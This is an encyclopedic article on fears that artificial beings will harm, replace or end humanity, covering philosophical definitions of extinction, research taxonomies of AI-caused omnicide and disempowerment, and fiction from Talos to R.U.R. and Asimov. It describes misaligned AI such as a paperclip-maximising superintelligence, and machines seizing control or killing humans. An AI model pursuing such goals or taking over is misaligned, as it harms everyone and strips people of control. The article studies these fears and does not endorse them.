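# The fear that artificial beings will replace or end humanity, in fiction, public debate and research

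## How does fearing harm from artificial beings differ from fearing humanity's replacement or extinction?

Artificial beings are creatures or machines that people make, or imagine making, to act on their own. Examples include the golem of Jewish legend, which is a servant made of clay, factory robots, and artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which are software that does work such as writing, planning or diagnosis that otherwise takes human thought. People often express two fears about such beings together. The first is that artificial beings will hurt, rule or impoverish people. The second is that they will replace humanity or that humanity will die out. The second fear has become more serious as AI companies try to build superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field.

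If a robot arm in a car factory swings the wrong way and breaks a worker's shoulder, she is in pain and loses three months' wages, and her colleagues demand a fence around the machine. If, some centuries from now, machines ran the mines, the power stations and the government, and no humans remained, there would be nobody to compensate or protect.

Humanity's disappearance would be a bigger event than any number of factory accidents, but there is good reason to think it also differs in kind. Injuries alone would not bring it about, because even a billion people with broken shoulders could still heal, sue and change the law. It could also happen without any injuries, if people living in comfort had fewer and fewer children until the last of them died of old age.

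The best-known argument for a difference in kind comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, and Émile Torres retells it in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (2025). Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Unlike most people, he thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because killing the last 1% would also prevent the existence of everyone who might have lived later. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people would live in the future if humanity lasted another ten million years.

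Some people reject Parfit's sum because they hold that nobody can be harmed by never existing. For them, as Torres explains, the catastrophe gets no worse after the last death. This dispute is about how bad extinction is, and even someone who disagrees with Parfit can distinguish a worker losing the use of an arm from a world losing everybody. Parfit also imagined a war that left nothing in humanity's place, whereas machines carry on in the empty world. People disagree sharply over whether the machines' survival makes the outcome better, worse or no different.

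### Four questions that separate the fears

The fear of harm concerns what artificial beings, or people using them, might do to humans while the species survives. The fear of replacement is that artificial beings will take humanity's place as the leading form of intelligent life, whether or not humans die out. The fear of extinction is that no humans will remain. To tell which fear someone has, it helps to ask who or what the world would lose, whether the human species would survive, what would exist afterwards, and whether anyone would have intended it.

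To fear harm is to fear that particular people, perhaps very many, will lose their health, income, privacy or freedom. The species survives, and the world is still a human one, but in worse condition. Much of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) deals with dangers of this sort. Its chapter on risks covers malicious use (cyberattacks, crime, manipulation), malfunctions, and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market. The report classes "loss of control" as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability, although it could in principle end in harm, replacement or extinction.

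With replacement, humanity loses the power to decide where the world is going. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a "permanent human disempowerment" in which humans stay numerous and even prosperous but no longer have any real influence over the course of civilisation. The loss is permanent only when people have no realistic way to regain that influence. Letting machines take decisions, or depending on them, does not meet this test as long as people could still take the decisions back or rewrite the rules.

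The word "replacement" causes some confusion because it also has an everyday meaning, which is losing one's work to a machine. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) uses "replacement doctrine" in a similar sense, for the expectation that AI will take over some or nearly all of people's work as producers of economic value. It puts humanity's permanent disempowerment, along with extinction, under a separate "extinction doctrine". A translator who says that AI is going to replace her usually means that she will lose her work. She fears harm, but she expects to be alive next year, looking for other work in a world that people still run.

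Extinction means the loss of every human being. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a catastrophe could kill billions without causing extinction, because populations are scattered across the planet and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, uses an equally strict definition in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and his colleagues counted only the complete loss of the species and excluded any disaster that left survivors who could rebuild. The definition doesn't specify what exists afterward, which might be machines, some altered descendant of humans, or only plants and animals.

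The question of intention distinguishes the stories people have in mind but, unlike the other three questions, not the fears themselves, since each fear has deliberate and accidental versions. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the AI researcher Andrew Critch and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman sort the ways AI might lead to the killing of all or almost all humans by who, if anyone, meant to kill. Their five possibilities are nobody, a state, an institution, an individual, and the AI itself.

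In the scenario where nobody meant to kill, robots win legal rights, then outnumber people as workers, consumers and voters. Farmland becomes worth more under solar panels than under crops, and most of the remaining humans starve. In the scenario for institutions, a robotics company at war with governments releases a deadly pathogen and hopes to bargain with the vaccine. The bargaining fails and most people die. Critch and Tsimerman classify this as intentional because the company meant to kill some people, much as a court may treat a bystander's death as murder when the killer was aiming at someone else. But nobody at the company wanted to end humanity, so an intention to harm can lead to an extinction that nobody intended.

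An AI system could do harm without any ill will. Researchers call a system misaligned if it pursues goals that its makers or users did not intend. In the standard example, someone tells a superintelligence to make as many paperclips as possible, and it uses up everything, including people, as raw material. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that asking whether AI will come to hate humanity is the wrong question, because badly specified goals, careless institutions and human misuse can each do terrible damage without a hostile or conscious machine.

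Vermeer told readers of Scientific American that none of the extinction scenarios his team studied could happen by accident, and that an AI would somehow have to acquire the objective of causing extinction. His apparent disagreement with Critch and Tsimerman comes partly from definitions. They count the death of "almost all" humans, while Vermeer requires the last isolated community to die as well, and an undirected process is most likely to miss such communities. The two analyses also examine different routes to extinction. Vermeer's team looked at nuclear weapons, pathogens and a deliberately overheated climate, none of which resembles an economy that gradually stops growing food. He does allow that someone might unintentionally create an AI able to carry out an extinction plan, so the process could still begin with an accident.

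### Torres's three kinds of extinction

If humans disappear, it may matter a good deal whether anything replaces them and what the replacement is like. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, gives separate names to outcomes that are all ordinarily called extinction. Terminal extinction means that *Homo sapiens* dies out for good, as the dodo did. Final extinction means that it also leaves no successors. Normative extinction means that humanity does have successors, but they lack something they ought to have.

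In one of Torres's cases, people use genetic engineering and implants to produce a new "posthuman" species, and the last ordinary humans later die out. This is terminal extinction but not final extinction, because the posthumans survive. In another, computer scientists build a population of intelligent machines, and humans then gradually die out. This is also terminal but not final extinction, although the machines have no biological link to humans. If the machines have no consciousness, meaning they have no subjective experience, then anyone who believes that value depends on consciousness will also call the outcome normative extinction and consider it as bad as having no successors.

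The paperclip machine kills everyone, so the extinction is terminal. Surprisingly, the extinction is not final, because Torres counts anything that comes after humanity, including the machine, as a successor. It is also normative, because a planet of paperclips lacks nearly everything that people care about.

In this scheme, terminal and final extinction are matters of fact, but normative extinction depends on who is judging. Two people who agree on every fact about the machines may still disagree over whether the machines lack something essential. Torres's idea of a successor is also very broad. A machine that outlived humanity by a week before breaking down would be a successor for that week, and final extinction would occur when it stopped.

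In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) also uses these distinctions to accuse some technologists who say they oppose human extinction of opposing only final extinction.

### What "humanity" might mean

Torres analyzes the word "extinction", and the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns analyzes the word "humanity" in *‘Humanity’*, an article for the journal *The Monist*. She begins with the dictionary sense, in which humanity is all living human beings taken together and so ends only when the last one dies. She then describes three situations in which humans are still alive but many people would hesitate to say that humanity had survived.

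In the case Finneron-Burns calls Last Man Standing, a catastrophe leaves a tiny population, perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves but can never rebuild. The species still exists, and a classical utilitarian, who adds up everyone's happiness, would prefer this to an empty planet if the survivors' lives were worth living. But Finneron-Burns suspects that most people would ask what the point was, and doubts that anyone who works to prevent human extinction would be comforted to hear that a few happy people had survived.

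In one thought experiment, the Stupid Virus spreads across the Earth and takes away people's ability to reason. Billions of *Homo sapiens* may go on eating, sleeping and having children, but without complex language, music or science. A reviewer suggested a version without the virus, in which people depend so heavily on technology that they lose their intelligence. If humanity has ended in such a scenario, then the word "humanity" must refer partly to what humans can do and have done.

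In the Hell on Earth case, there are as many people as before and their minds are intact, but they all lead wretched lives, for example because of a ruined climate or a totalitarian world government. If humanity has ended in this case too, then its survival must require people to flourish.

"Humanity" might refer to the species, to its abilities and achievements, or to its flourishing. Neither of the last two requires a human body. Finneron-Burns imagines that people have copied their minds into computers, or that AI has become conscious, and that the resulting machines reason, make art, do science and enjoy their existence, perhaps for longer and with less pain than humans do. If humanity consists in those activities, it continues even when no human beings remain. Some philosophers accept this. Nick Bostrom, whose writings did much to establish the study of extinction risks, defines humanity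 as intelligent life that originates on Earth. Toby Ord writes in *The Precipice* (2020) that his use of "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to.

Finneron-Burns instead defines humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing", and every part must be present. On this definition, humanity ends in all three of her cases, and it ends when machines replace people, even if the machines can do everything that people did. She justifies including bodies with a distinction from the philosopher Bernard Williams. Whether humans or robots write the symphonies may make no difference from the point of view of the cosmos, but it matters to human beings because they feel kinship with their own kind.

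Her definition fits many people's reactions to the cases, but those reactions have another possible explanation. Someone who asks what the point of the last couple's survival is may believe that humanity still exists but has lost its value or its prospects. Finneron-Burns raises this possibility when she discusses the philosopher Johann Frick, who holds that the value of humanity gives people a reason to keep it flourishing. She asks whether humanity ends when the flourishing stops or lives on without its value, and her cases do not settle the question. Her definition also implies that if the tyranny in Hell on Earth collapsed after two hundred years and people began to thrive again, humanity would have died out and come back. She could avoid this by requiring the loss to be permanent.

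The same choice arises in defining existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) finds two faults with the simplest definition of an existential catastrophe, the extinction of the human species. First, humans will inevitably die out, if only because the universe will eventually be unable to support life, so the catastrophe must lie in dying out too early. Second, from an impartial point of view, human extinction need not be a catastrophe if whatever replaces humans is also intelligent and sentient. She therefore revises the definition to the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth. She finds even this too narrow for her purposes because it excludes disasters that leave survivors, such as a permanent, oppressive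 world government.

Greaves could therefore say that a planet of thriving, conscious machines need not be a catastrophe, while Finneron-Burns could say of the same planet that humanity is gone and that the machines' presence makes that no better. This is why Torres calls the sentence "I oppose human extinction" meaningless until the speaker explains its terms.

### Four outcomes compared

The table puts the questions to four outcomes that people commonly fear from AI.

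| Outcome | Who or what the world loses | Does the species survive? | What exists afterwards | Did anyone intend it? | Which fear, and which of Torres's terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass job loss | Many people's income, security and standing | Yes | A human society, probably more unequal | Employers meant to cut costs; few meant to impoverish anyone | Harm; no extinction |
| Permanent rule by machines | Humanity's say over its own future | Yes | People living in a world that machines direct | Possibly no one, if people handed over control bit by bit | Replacement; no extinction |
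| Voluntary dwindling with AI heirs | The species, though nobody dies early | No | The AI heirs | People chose not to have children; they may not have meant to end the species | Replacement and extinction; terminal, not final, and normative if the heirs lack something essential |
| Killing of everyone by machines without consciousness | Every living person and all later generations | No | Machines that experience nothing | Perhaps the machines' makers, perhaps no one | Replacement and extinction; terminal and normative, not final |

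The fear of mass job loss is clearly a fear of harm. Losing their jobs could be a disaster for hundreds of millions of people, but they would still be there to vote, strike or retrain. The fear would move towards one of replacement only if losing their work also made people lose their influence over everything else, which would have to be argued separately.

Permanent rule by machines is replacement without extinction. None of Torres's terms applies, since humans are still alive and nothing has come after them. On Finneron-Burns's definition, whether humanity survives depends on what life under the machines is like. If the rulers are cruel, people are living in Hell on Earth. If the rulers are so helpful that people forget how to think, the result is close to the Stupid Virus. But if people stay clever, cultured and content and lack only power, humanity seems to have survived, because self-government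 is not on her list, unless flourishing requires it. Sienicki and Sienicki would count even this comfortable version as an existential outcome if humans could never regain their influence and losing it drastically curtailed humanity's future.

The case in which humanity dwindles voluntarily divides people most. It involves no violence, and Critch and Tsimerman leave extinction through falling birth rates out of their taxonomy. Someone who thinks extinction is bad only because of suffering and early death has little to object to. On Greaves's account, it need not be a catastrophe, provided that the heirs are sentient and do well. Finneron-Burns would say that humanity had ended.

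Almost anyone would call the killing of everyone by unconscious machines a horror, and it would be no less terrible if the machines went on to create great numbers of other beings with very good lives. But Greaves notes that in this unusual case the killing might not be an *existential* catastrophe, because the long future might still hold most of the value it would otherwise have held. Whether an event counts as an existential catastrophe depends on its effect on the whole future, and the people alive today are a very small part of that.

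Extinction can also occur without replacement. Suppose a small group of people used an AI system to design a pathogen that killed everyone, including them. With nobody to run the power stations, the computers would lose power within weeks. AI would have helped to end humanity, but no artificial being would have replaced it. In Torres's terms this is final extinction, and it requires AI to do much less than the last row of the table does, because the system only has to answer its users' questions. An AI that set out to kill everyone by itself would, as Vermeer argues, have to keep working after human society had begun to collapse, because killing the last survivors would take further effort. It would therefore outlast humanity at least briefly, which by Torres's definition would make it humanity's successor.

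## When did people begin to fear for the species, and not only for themselves?

Stories about artificial beings are nearly three thousand years old, and for most of that time the beings threatened particular people, such as an invader or their own maker. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), a man fears that the descendants of his creations might wipe out humanity. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler argued in a newspaper that machines would take humanity's place but treat people kindly. Neither idea would have made much sense to most educated Europeans before the eighteenth century, because they believed that species last forever.

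### Talos, the golem and the bronze heads

In Homer's *Iliad*, from the eighth century BC, the god Hephaestus has golden maidens who can think and speak. They help him in his forge and threaten nobody. *The automaton chronicles* (Cave and Dihal, 2018) calls this arguably the oldest known story of something like AI. The bronze giant Talos is more dangerous. In the *Argonautica*, an epic from the third century BC, he patrols the shores of Crete and throws boulders at invaders. There is only one Talos, so the danger ends when the sorceress Medea bewitches him and he scrapes his ankle on a rock, draining the fluid that keeps him alive.

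According to medieval rumour, the scholars Roger Bacon and Albertus Magnus had each made a bronze head that could answer any question. The head attacks no one, but in some versions people who mistrust it destroy it. Cave and Dihal read such tales as warnings to makers who seek a power that no mortal should have.

The golem is usually a servant too, but in some versions told in Prague in the early nineteenth century it was disobedient and destructive, according to a column in the Taipei Times (2023). In a version Jacob Grimm published in 1808, the clay servant grows taller every day, until its owner can no longer reach its forehead to rub out the letter that keeps it alive. He orders it to pull off his boots, and when it bends down he rubs out the letter. The clay collapses on top of him and kills him.

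Greek myth contains some partial exceptions. The poet Hesiod tells how Hephaestus moulded Pandora, the first woman, out of earth, and how she let sickness and toil loose on mankind. Hesiod traces all women back to her, but these descendants are half of humanity and not its rivals, and people go on living after Pandora, only less happily. Hesiod also describes races of gold, silver and bronze people whom the gods made and who gave way to others. The *Argonautica* calls Talos the last of the bronze race, a survivor of a people already replaced. One kind could give way to another in these myths, but the gods arranged it, and the newcomers were human.

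Cave and Dihal see a long shift from fantasies of trusty mechanical helpers to a fear of creatures that "supersede humanity itself", a theme they find most fully developed in the twentieth century. Their three-page survey covers mostly Greek and European material, so an older tale of replacement may well exist elsewhere. In the stories they cover, the victims remain few for a very long time. As late as 1816, in E. T. A. Hoffmann's story *The Sandman*, the harm comes to one young man, who kills himself after learning that the woman he loves is an automaton.

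### How extinction became thinkable

People have long told stories about the end of the world, but the historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan argues that human extinction is a different and much newer idea. In an apocalypse, the end has a moral meaning, and gods or souls remain to find meaning in it. Moynihan calls extinction "the ending of sense" because the planets would keep turning with nobody left to care.

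Plato wrote of cataclysms that had wiped out earlier humanities, and Lucretius wrote of humankind perishing, but both expected nature to eventually replace what was lost, as Moynihan recounts in *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (2020). In *Existential risk and human extinction* (2020), Moynihan connects this confidence with the principle of plenitude, the belief that nature leaves no genuine possibility unrealised for ever. On this view, a lost species must eventually reappear, here or elsewhere. Astronomy at first made the belief easier to hold, because people who learned that the Earth was one planet among many generally assumed that the others had humanlike inhabitants too.

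Fossils did much to make people fear for the species. In the 1740s naturalists puzzled over reports of huge fossil remains from Siberia and America that seemed to belong to no living animal. In the 1750s the naturalist Buffon wondered which animals would succeed humans on Earth once people were gone. Baron d'Holbach suggested in the 1770s that humans might exist only on Earth, and so would never return if the planet were destroyed. By 1800 the French anatomist Georges Cuvier had identified 23 extinct species, and he thought that repeated catastrophes had killed off scores of creatures.

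Novelists soon took up the subject. Jean-Baptiste Cousin de Grainville published the first fiction about a "last man" in 1805. Ten years later the volcano Tambora erupted in Indonesia, and its dust ruined harvests around the world. Storms in the summer of 1816 trapped Lord Byron, Percy Shelley and Mary Shelley in a villa in Switzerland, where they discussed humanity's long-term prospects, according to The Conversation's *The end of the world*. Mary Shelley began *Frankenstein* that summer. In *The Last Man* (1826), she described a pandemic that ends the human race and leaves the rest of nature alive.

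To fear that artificial beings will replace humanity, people must also believe that such beings can multiply. Eighteenth-century automata imitated many features of living things, but they could not reproduce, so an inventor had to build each one. Jacques de Vaucanson's mechanical duck of 1739 had more than 400 moving parts in each wing and appeared to eat and defecate, although its droppings were ready-made pellets from a hidden compartment.

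### Why Victor Frankenstein destroys the mate

In the 1818 text of *Frankenstein*, which Project Gutenberg reproduces, Victor Frankenstein makes a living creature whom other people shun and attack. The creature asks Victor to make a female of his own kind, and promises that the pair will go to the wilds of South America, live on acorns and berries, and never trouble anyone again. Victor refuses because together they "might desolate the world". He later gives in because he fears the creature and thinks a maker owes his creature what happiness he can give.

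Later, in a hut in Orkney, Victor reconsiders with the female creature half finished. She may be far more malignant than her mate. He has sworn to keep away from people, but she may refuse to honour a bargain made before she existed. The two may hate each other. She may also prefer human men and leave him, which would give him a new grievance. So far, Victor fears only the harm that one or two violent beings can do.

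Frankenstein then supposes that the pair do leave Europe. Their desire for affection would soon lead to children, "a race of devils" who might make the existence of the human species "precarious and full of terror". He also imagines future ages cursing him for risking "the existence of the whole human race" for his own peace. Then he looks up, sees the creature grinning at the window, and tears the female to pieces.

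Victor fears that the two creatures will loathe each other, and also that their children will threaten the human species. These outcomes conflict, because creatures who loathe each other will have no children. They may still do a great deal of damage, but they endanger the species only if they accept each other as mates.

Victor's reasoning also has gaps. He never considers making the female unable to bear children, though he is building her himself. He does not explain why a few families living on acorns in a wilderness would come into conflict with the rest of the world. Most of all, he assumes that the children will be devils, though the creature has already given him a reason to doubt this: "My vices are the children of a forced solitude." If so, children who grew up with loving parents would have no cause for malice. Events in the novel partly support the creature's claim, since he once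 saved a girl from drowning and a man shot him for it. But he had also strangled a small boy before he asked for a mate, so Victor had reason to distrust his promises.

Victor's argument depends on the newcomers being wicked. He doesn't make the stronger argument that even a good-natured race, if it were hardier than humans and content with coarser food, might crowd them out over many generations.

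The creature vows vengeance on all mankind, but his victims all belong to Victor's circle, and he alone never endangers humanity. He kills Victor's little brother William after hearing the family name, then plants a portrait on a young woman, Justine, who is hanged for the murder. After Victor destroys the mate, the creature kills Victor's friend Clerval and, on the wedding night, Victor's bride Elizabeth. Victor's father dies soon afterwards, and Victor himself dies in the Arctic while hunting the creature. The creature then promises to burn himself, partly so that nobody can use his remains to make another like him.

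Victor has good reason to expect reprisals, so he accepts a likely harm to people he loves to prevent an uncertain disaster for everyone. On his deathbed he still thinks he was right to refuse, because his duties to his fellow humans involved "a greater proportion of happiness or misery" than his duty to the creature. Readers can't tell whether he was right, because the race he feared never comes into being.

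The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov later used the term "Frankenstein complex", which the Taipei Times column explains as the fear that humanity's doubles will become sentient and replace or destroy it. The term combines the creature's murders with Victor's speculation about its descendants. Moynihan's timeline overlooks that speculation. It includes Mary Shelley for *The Last Man* but leaves out *Frankenstein*, and it credits the first speculation about extinction through human action to the Russian writer Vladimir Odoevsky in 1844, although Victor had worried about causing human extinction 26 years earlier.

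### Butler's argument about machines

Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) supplied what Victor's reasoning lacked, an explanation of how one kind could displace another without malice. Cuvier had attributed extinctions to catastrophes, but Darwin described them as ordinary events that resulted from small advantages adding up over long periods. Harper (2021) argues in *Elites Against Extinction* that no other text did as much to change how the English-speaking world of the nineteenth century thought about human extinction, because people can foresee and perhaps prevent a slow, regular process.

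Butler was living in New Zealand when he applied the idea to machinery. His letter *Darwin Among the Machines* appeared in the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* on 13 June 1863, signed "Cellarius". In it he proposes that machines are a new kingdom of life, following the mineral, vegetable and animal kingdoms. He traces their descent from the lever to the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of the day. Machines vary as living things do, he argues, and the watch, which developed from the clumsy clocks of the thirteenth century, may one day drive clocks to extinction. People keep and improve the machines that serve them best, so machines are selected for their usefulness to people, much as plants and animals are shaped by natural selection. Butler also claims that machines are changing enormously faster than any animal.

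Butler then asks what sort of creature will succeed humanity as ruler of the Earth, a question he says he has often heard debated. He answers that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". Inventors keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and that power will do for machines what intellect did for humans. He predicts that people will eventually be the inferior race. Machines will surpass them even in character, because machines will have no greed, jealousy or guilt.

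Butler expects the machines to replace humanity, but not to kill anyone or end the species. He thinks people will be to the machines what horses and dogs are to people, and will probably live better than they do now. The machines will need people to feed them, repair them, deal with their dead and, above all, help them breed, so it will be in their interest to treat people well. Butler thinks the change has already begun, because more people every day spend their lives tending machines.

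Butler calls for "war to the death" against the machines, in which people would destroy every one of them and return to the primeval condition of the race. He argues that if anyone objects that this is impossible, it only proves that people are already slaves.

Butler moves too quickly from dependence to subjection. A city depends on its water pipes without being governed by them. Dependence amounts to subjection only if the thing people depend on can direct what they do, and Butler shows at most that machines may acquire that ability later. His prediction that machines will treat people kindly is also open to doubt, because it rests on their need for human help in reproducing. Butler allows that they may eventually develop reproductive organs of their own, though he thinks the day of "a fertile union between two steam engines" is a long way off.

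The comparison with natural selection has a more basic difficulty, which is that if people choose the most useful machines to survive, the result should be machines that serve people better. Butler dealt with this as he reworked the letter, first for a London paper in 1865 and then at greater length for *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about an imaginary country whose inhabitants have abolished advanced machinery. The narrator translates the treatise that persuaded them, the "Book of the Machines". Its fictional author observes that machines cannot compete with one another directly, so people do the competing for them. Anyone who stops improving his machines loses to a rival who continues. Each owner chooses what is useful to him, but together their choices make everyone more dependent on machines, even if nobody wants that.

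The treatise also answers the objection that machines cannot breed. Red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, yet nobody denies that clover has a reproductive system. Machines already make most other machines, and the people who assist them may be playing the part of the bees. The treatise argues that the absence of consciousness in present machines proves little, because molluscs do not have much of it either and animals have since developed far beyond molluscs. The Erewhonians are convinced and destroy every invention of the previous 271 years. They settle on that limit after a long dispute over whether to spare a type of laundry mangle. Another Erewhonian writer objects that machines are extra limbs, which people wear outside their bodies, and that destroying them would cripple humanity.

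### Was Butler joking?

The mangle suggests that Butler was joking at least some of the time, and so does his assurance in the letter that machines will be kind to people because people are so kind to cattle and sheep. He adds that eating meat has greatly increased the animals' happiness.

Several early reviewers thought the chapters on machines were meant to make Darwin's theory look absurd. In the preface to the second edition, Butler denies this and professes "the most profound admiration" for Darwin. He hints that the chapters, as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy", were aimed at a different book. He told Darwin privately that he meant *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which the bishop Joseph Butler defended Christianity by comparing it with the workings of nature. If so, the machine argument parodies reasoning by analogy, and Samuel Butler knew that a likeness between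 engines and animals does not prove that engines will evolve as animals did.

Yet Butler kept returning to machines for years. The scholar Herbert Sussman has suggested that Butler meant the evolution of machines whimsically but may have been genuinely interested in whether living things are a kind of mechanism. Butler's preface of 1901 fits this reading. He recalls a second newspaper article, which introduced the idea that machines are extra limbs and eventually led him to a biological theory he considered "quite sound". He does not say in either preface that he expected machines to rule.

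Although Butler was joking, he had noticed that humanity could lose its dominant position without a war, through a series of improvements that each seemed sensible. His letter shows that someone could think of this in 1863, but it is weaker evidence that anyone seriously feared it.

The same caution applies to George Eliot's *Shadows of the Coming Race* (1879). Her narrator has been looking at the Bank of England's automatic coin-weighing machine and wonders whether "steely organisms" will supersede humanity. His friend Trost replies that machines are slaves and extensions of the human body: "When we cease, they cease." The narrator asks what would happen if a machine could find its own materials, repair itself and reproduce by budding. He imagines that people, with less and less to do, would already have grown feeble, and that natural selection would then "drive men altogether out of the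 field". The machines would hold mute discussions without feeling anything, on a planet with "no consciousness there even to enjoy the silence". Unlike Butler's humans, who survive as pets and stable hands, Eliot's die out and leave heirs that have no conscious experience. In Torres's terms, this is terminal extinction and, for anyone who values consciousness, also normative extinction.

When Trost asks whose premises these are, the narrator says that "Nobody really holds them." In *Artificial Intelligence*, Small (2020) reads the piece as deliberate exaggeration. She notes that the narrator jumps from a machine that weighs coins to one that could find true premises, and from a guess that machines might reproduce by budding to a firm conclusion about humanity's fate. Trost's optimism is just as exaggerated, and Small thinks it is a mistake to attribute either man's opinion to Eliot.

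People in the nineteenth century did sometimes fear for the species in earnest, but the best-documented cases don't involve machines. In the 1830s Biela's comet caused concern when astronomers realised that its orbit crossed the Earth's. After 1859, according to Moynihan, confidence in evolutionary progress pushed the fear of extinction aside, and people worried instead about degeneration, the biological decline of humanity. Harper thinks the fear of extinction survived in that worry, and he criticises Moynihan's book for never using the word "eugenics" in its 424 pages. Darwin's cousin Francis Galton started the eugenics movement in 1883. Many of the British intellectuals Harper describes believed that the greatest threat to humanity's survival was humanity itself, and the eugenicists among them proposed controlling who had children to counter it.

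## How has fiction since 1920 told the story?

Samuel Butler imagined machines displacing humanity without a fight, while Victor Frankenstein destroyed the creature's mate to prevent a fight he feared. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920, revised 1921), which combines these ideas, people stop having children, and then their artificial workers massacre them. The first performance was in a Czech provincial town on 2 January 1921, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Karel Čapek’s robots took on a life of their own*. The play introduced the word "robot", from *robota*, Czech for the forced labour of serfs. Jordan's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word ‘Robot’* reports translations into more than 30 languages. Later writers and film-makers borrowed the massacre far more often than the end of human births.

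### The order of events in *R.U.R.*

The title stands for Rossum's Universal Robots, a company that manufactures workers on an island. The robots are made of flesh, not metal. The factory mixes their tissue in vats, spins their nerves and veins in a mill, and assembles the robots like cars. Old Rossum, the inventor, wanted to make a complete human being to prove that nobody needed God. His nephew, an engineer, left out whatever a worker didn't need, such as happiness and playing the violin. A robot costs $120, does the work of two and a half people, lasts twenty years at most and doesn't fear death.

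The fear of harm first appears when Alquist, the company's builder, says that every worker in the world will be out of a job. The director, Domin, agrees. He expects some terrible things to happen along the way, but says that in ten years goods will cost nothing and people will have no task except to perfect themselves.

Ten years later, workers have smashed robots, and armed robots have killed many people in return. Governments have bought robots as soldiers. Domin's wife, Helena, learns from a newspaper that robot troops have massacred more than 700,000 people in the Balkans, and notices that a human commander gave the order.

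In two shorter items, the same newspaper reports that robots in Le Havre have founded a union and that another week has passed without a recorded birth. The play therefore introduces human extinction through a news report, while most robots still obey orders.

The characters disagree about why the births have stopped. Helena's old nurse thinks God is punishing people for making robots. Alquist blames a life of comfort, in which nobody has to work or suffer any more and people only amuse themselves. He calls sterility "man's last achievement". Dr Gall, the head of research, says the world no longer needs people, almost as if making robots had offended nature. None of them offers a biological mechanism, and it is hard to think of one, since idleness does not make people infertile.

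The play is less definite than Jordan, who concludes that humanity was doomed before the revolt. Helena burns both copies of the instructions for making robots because she believes robots are why people have no children. Gall later reckons that the existing robots will wear out within twenty years and leave the world to whoever remains, even if only a few savages on an island, but the revolt removes that chance.

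In their leaflets, the rebel robots call on the robots of the world to "exterminate mankind", sparing neither men nor women but preserving the factories and railways, and then to go back to work. The directors, besieged in Domin's house, argue about who is to blame. Gall confesses that he secretly made some robots more irritable. Helena admits that she begged him to make them more human, hoping they would hate people less. Busman, the commercial director, calculates that Gall altered only a few hundred robots, roughly one in a million, and concludes that the real cause must be how many robots there are. Customers everywhere wanted them, and the company filled the orders. Butler's imaginary author had made a similar point about owners who cannot afford to stop improving their machines.

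Busman then proposes giving the robots Rossum's manuscript in exchange for safe passage for the thirty or so people on the island. Domin warns that they would be selling "the fate of mankind", because humanity would never be free of the robots again, but says he would not hesitate to do it for the people he loves. Three colleagues vote to sell. Victor Frankenstein had made the opposite choice when he exposed the people he loved to revenge in order to protect humanity. The men then find ashes in the fireplace and realize that the manuscript has been burned.

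In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the robots kill every human except Alquist, whom they spare because he works with his hands. Their leader, Radius, announces that the era of man is over. Robots have replaced people, and humanity will die out with Alquist, who is old.

### Which kind of extinction is it?

In the last act of *R.U.R.*, the robots rule the world but cannot reproduce. Their machines produce only lumps of bloody flesh. They have lengthened their working hours, and they are running out of room to store the goods they have made for the next generation. They beg Alquist to rediscover the formula, but he is a builder and knows no chemistry. He starts to dissect a living robot but cannot go through with it.

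Alquist then overhears two of Gall's robots, Primus and a second Helena, teasing each other about their hair. He tells each in turn that he is going to dissect the other, and each offers to die instead. He calls them Adam and Eve and sends them out into the world.

Once Alquist dies, *Homo sapiens* will be gone, which is terminal extinction in Torres's sense. It will also be final extinction if Primus and Helena cannot have children, because the last robots will wear out and leave no successors. Čapek does not settle whether they can. The robots complain that people did not make them able to breed, and nobody mentions that Gall changed that. Alquist takes the couple's love as proof that they can have children and reads aloud the verse from Genesis about being fruitful and multiplying. The 1922 New York production removed the doubt by showing the robot Helena with a baby in its final scene,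 as the drama critic John Corbin noted.

The answer to the normative question depends on who is judging. Alquist insists that robots are machines, not life, until the robot couple's love and self-sacrifice change his mind. He ends the play rejoicing that life will not perish, though "we" have. By his standard, the heirs lack nothing essential. The summary in an early English edition, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, goes further and declares that "mankind is about to start afresh", as though the couple were simply people. Čapek saw the ending as hopeful, with humanity surviving in a different form, and was disappointed that critics found the play so bleak. On Finneron-Burns's definition, which requires human bodies, the answer depends on whether a body of different chemistry counts as human, which is harder to decide than whether a computer does.

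Alquist also finds it easier to be cheerful because Primus and Helena, as far as anyone in the play knows, killed nobody. The robots who did the killing are outside and still run the government.

### Asimov's case against the Frankenstein complex

Isaac Asimov thought *R.U.R.* was a terribly bad play and was tired of its plot. The robot stories he began publishing in 1940 treat the fear of robots as something to explain and, mostly, to cure. He called this fear the "Frankenstein complex". According to *Life, but not as we know it* (Goode, 2018), it includes the worry that disaster may come even if engineers carefully program safeguards into their machines.

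Asimov treated the danger as an engineering problem. In *The Rest of the Robots* (1964), he pointed out that knives have handles and staircases have banisters because their makers knew the dangers, and he saw no reason why robots should be different. His robots obey three laws: they may not harm a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm; they must obey orders unless that would break the first law; and they must protect themselves unless that would break either of the others. With these laws in his brain, Radius would have kept working in the library. Goode thinks the stories were meant to excite readers about robots while reassuring them that scientists can prevent a catastrophe.

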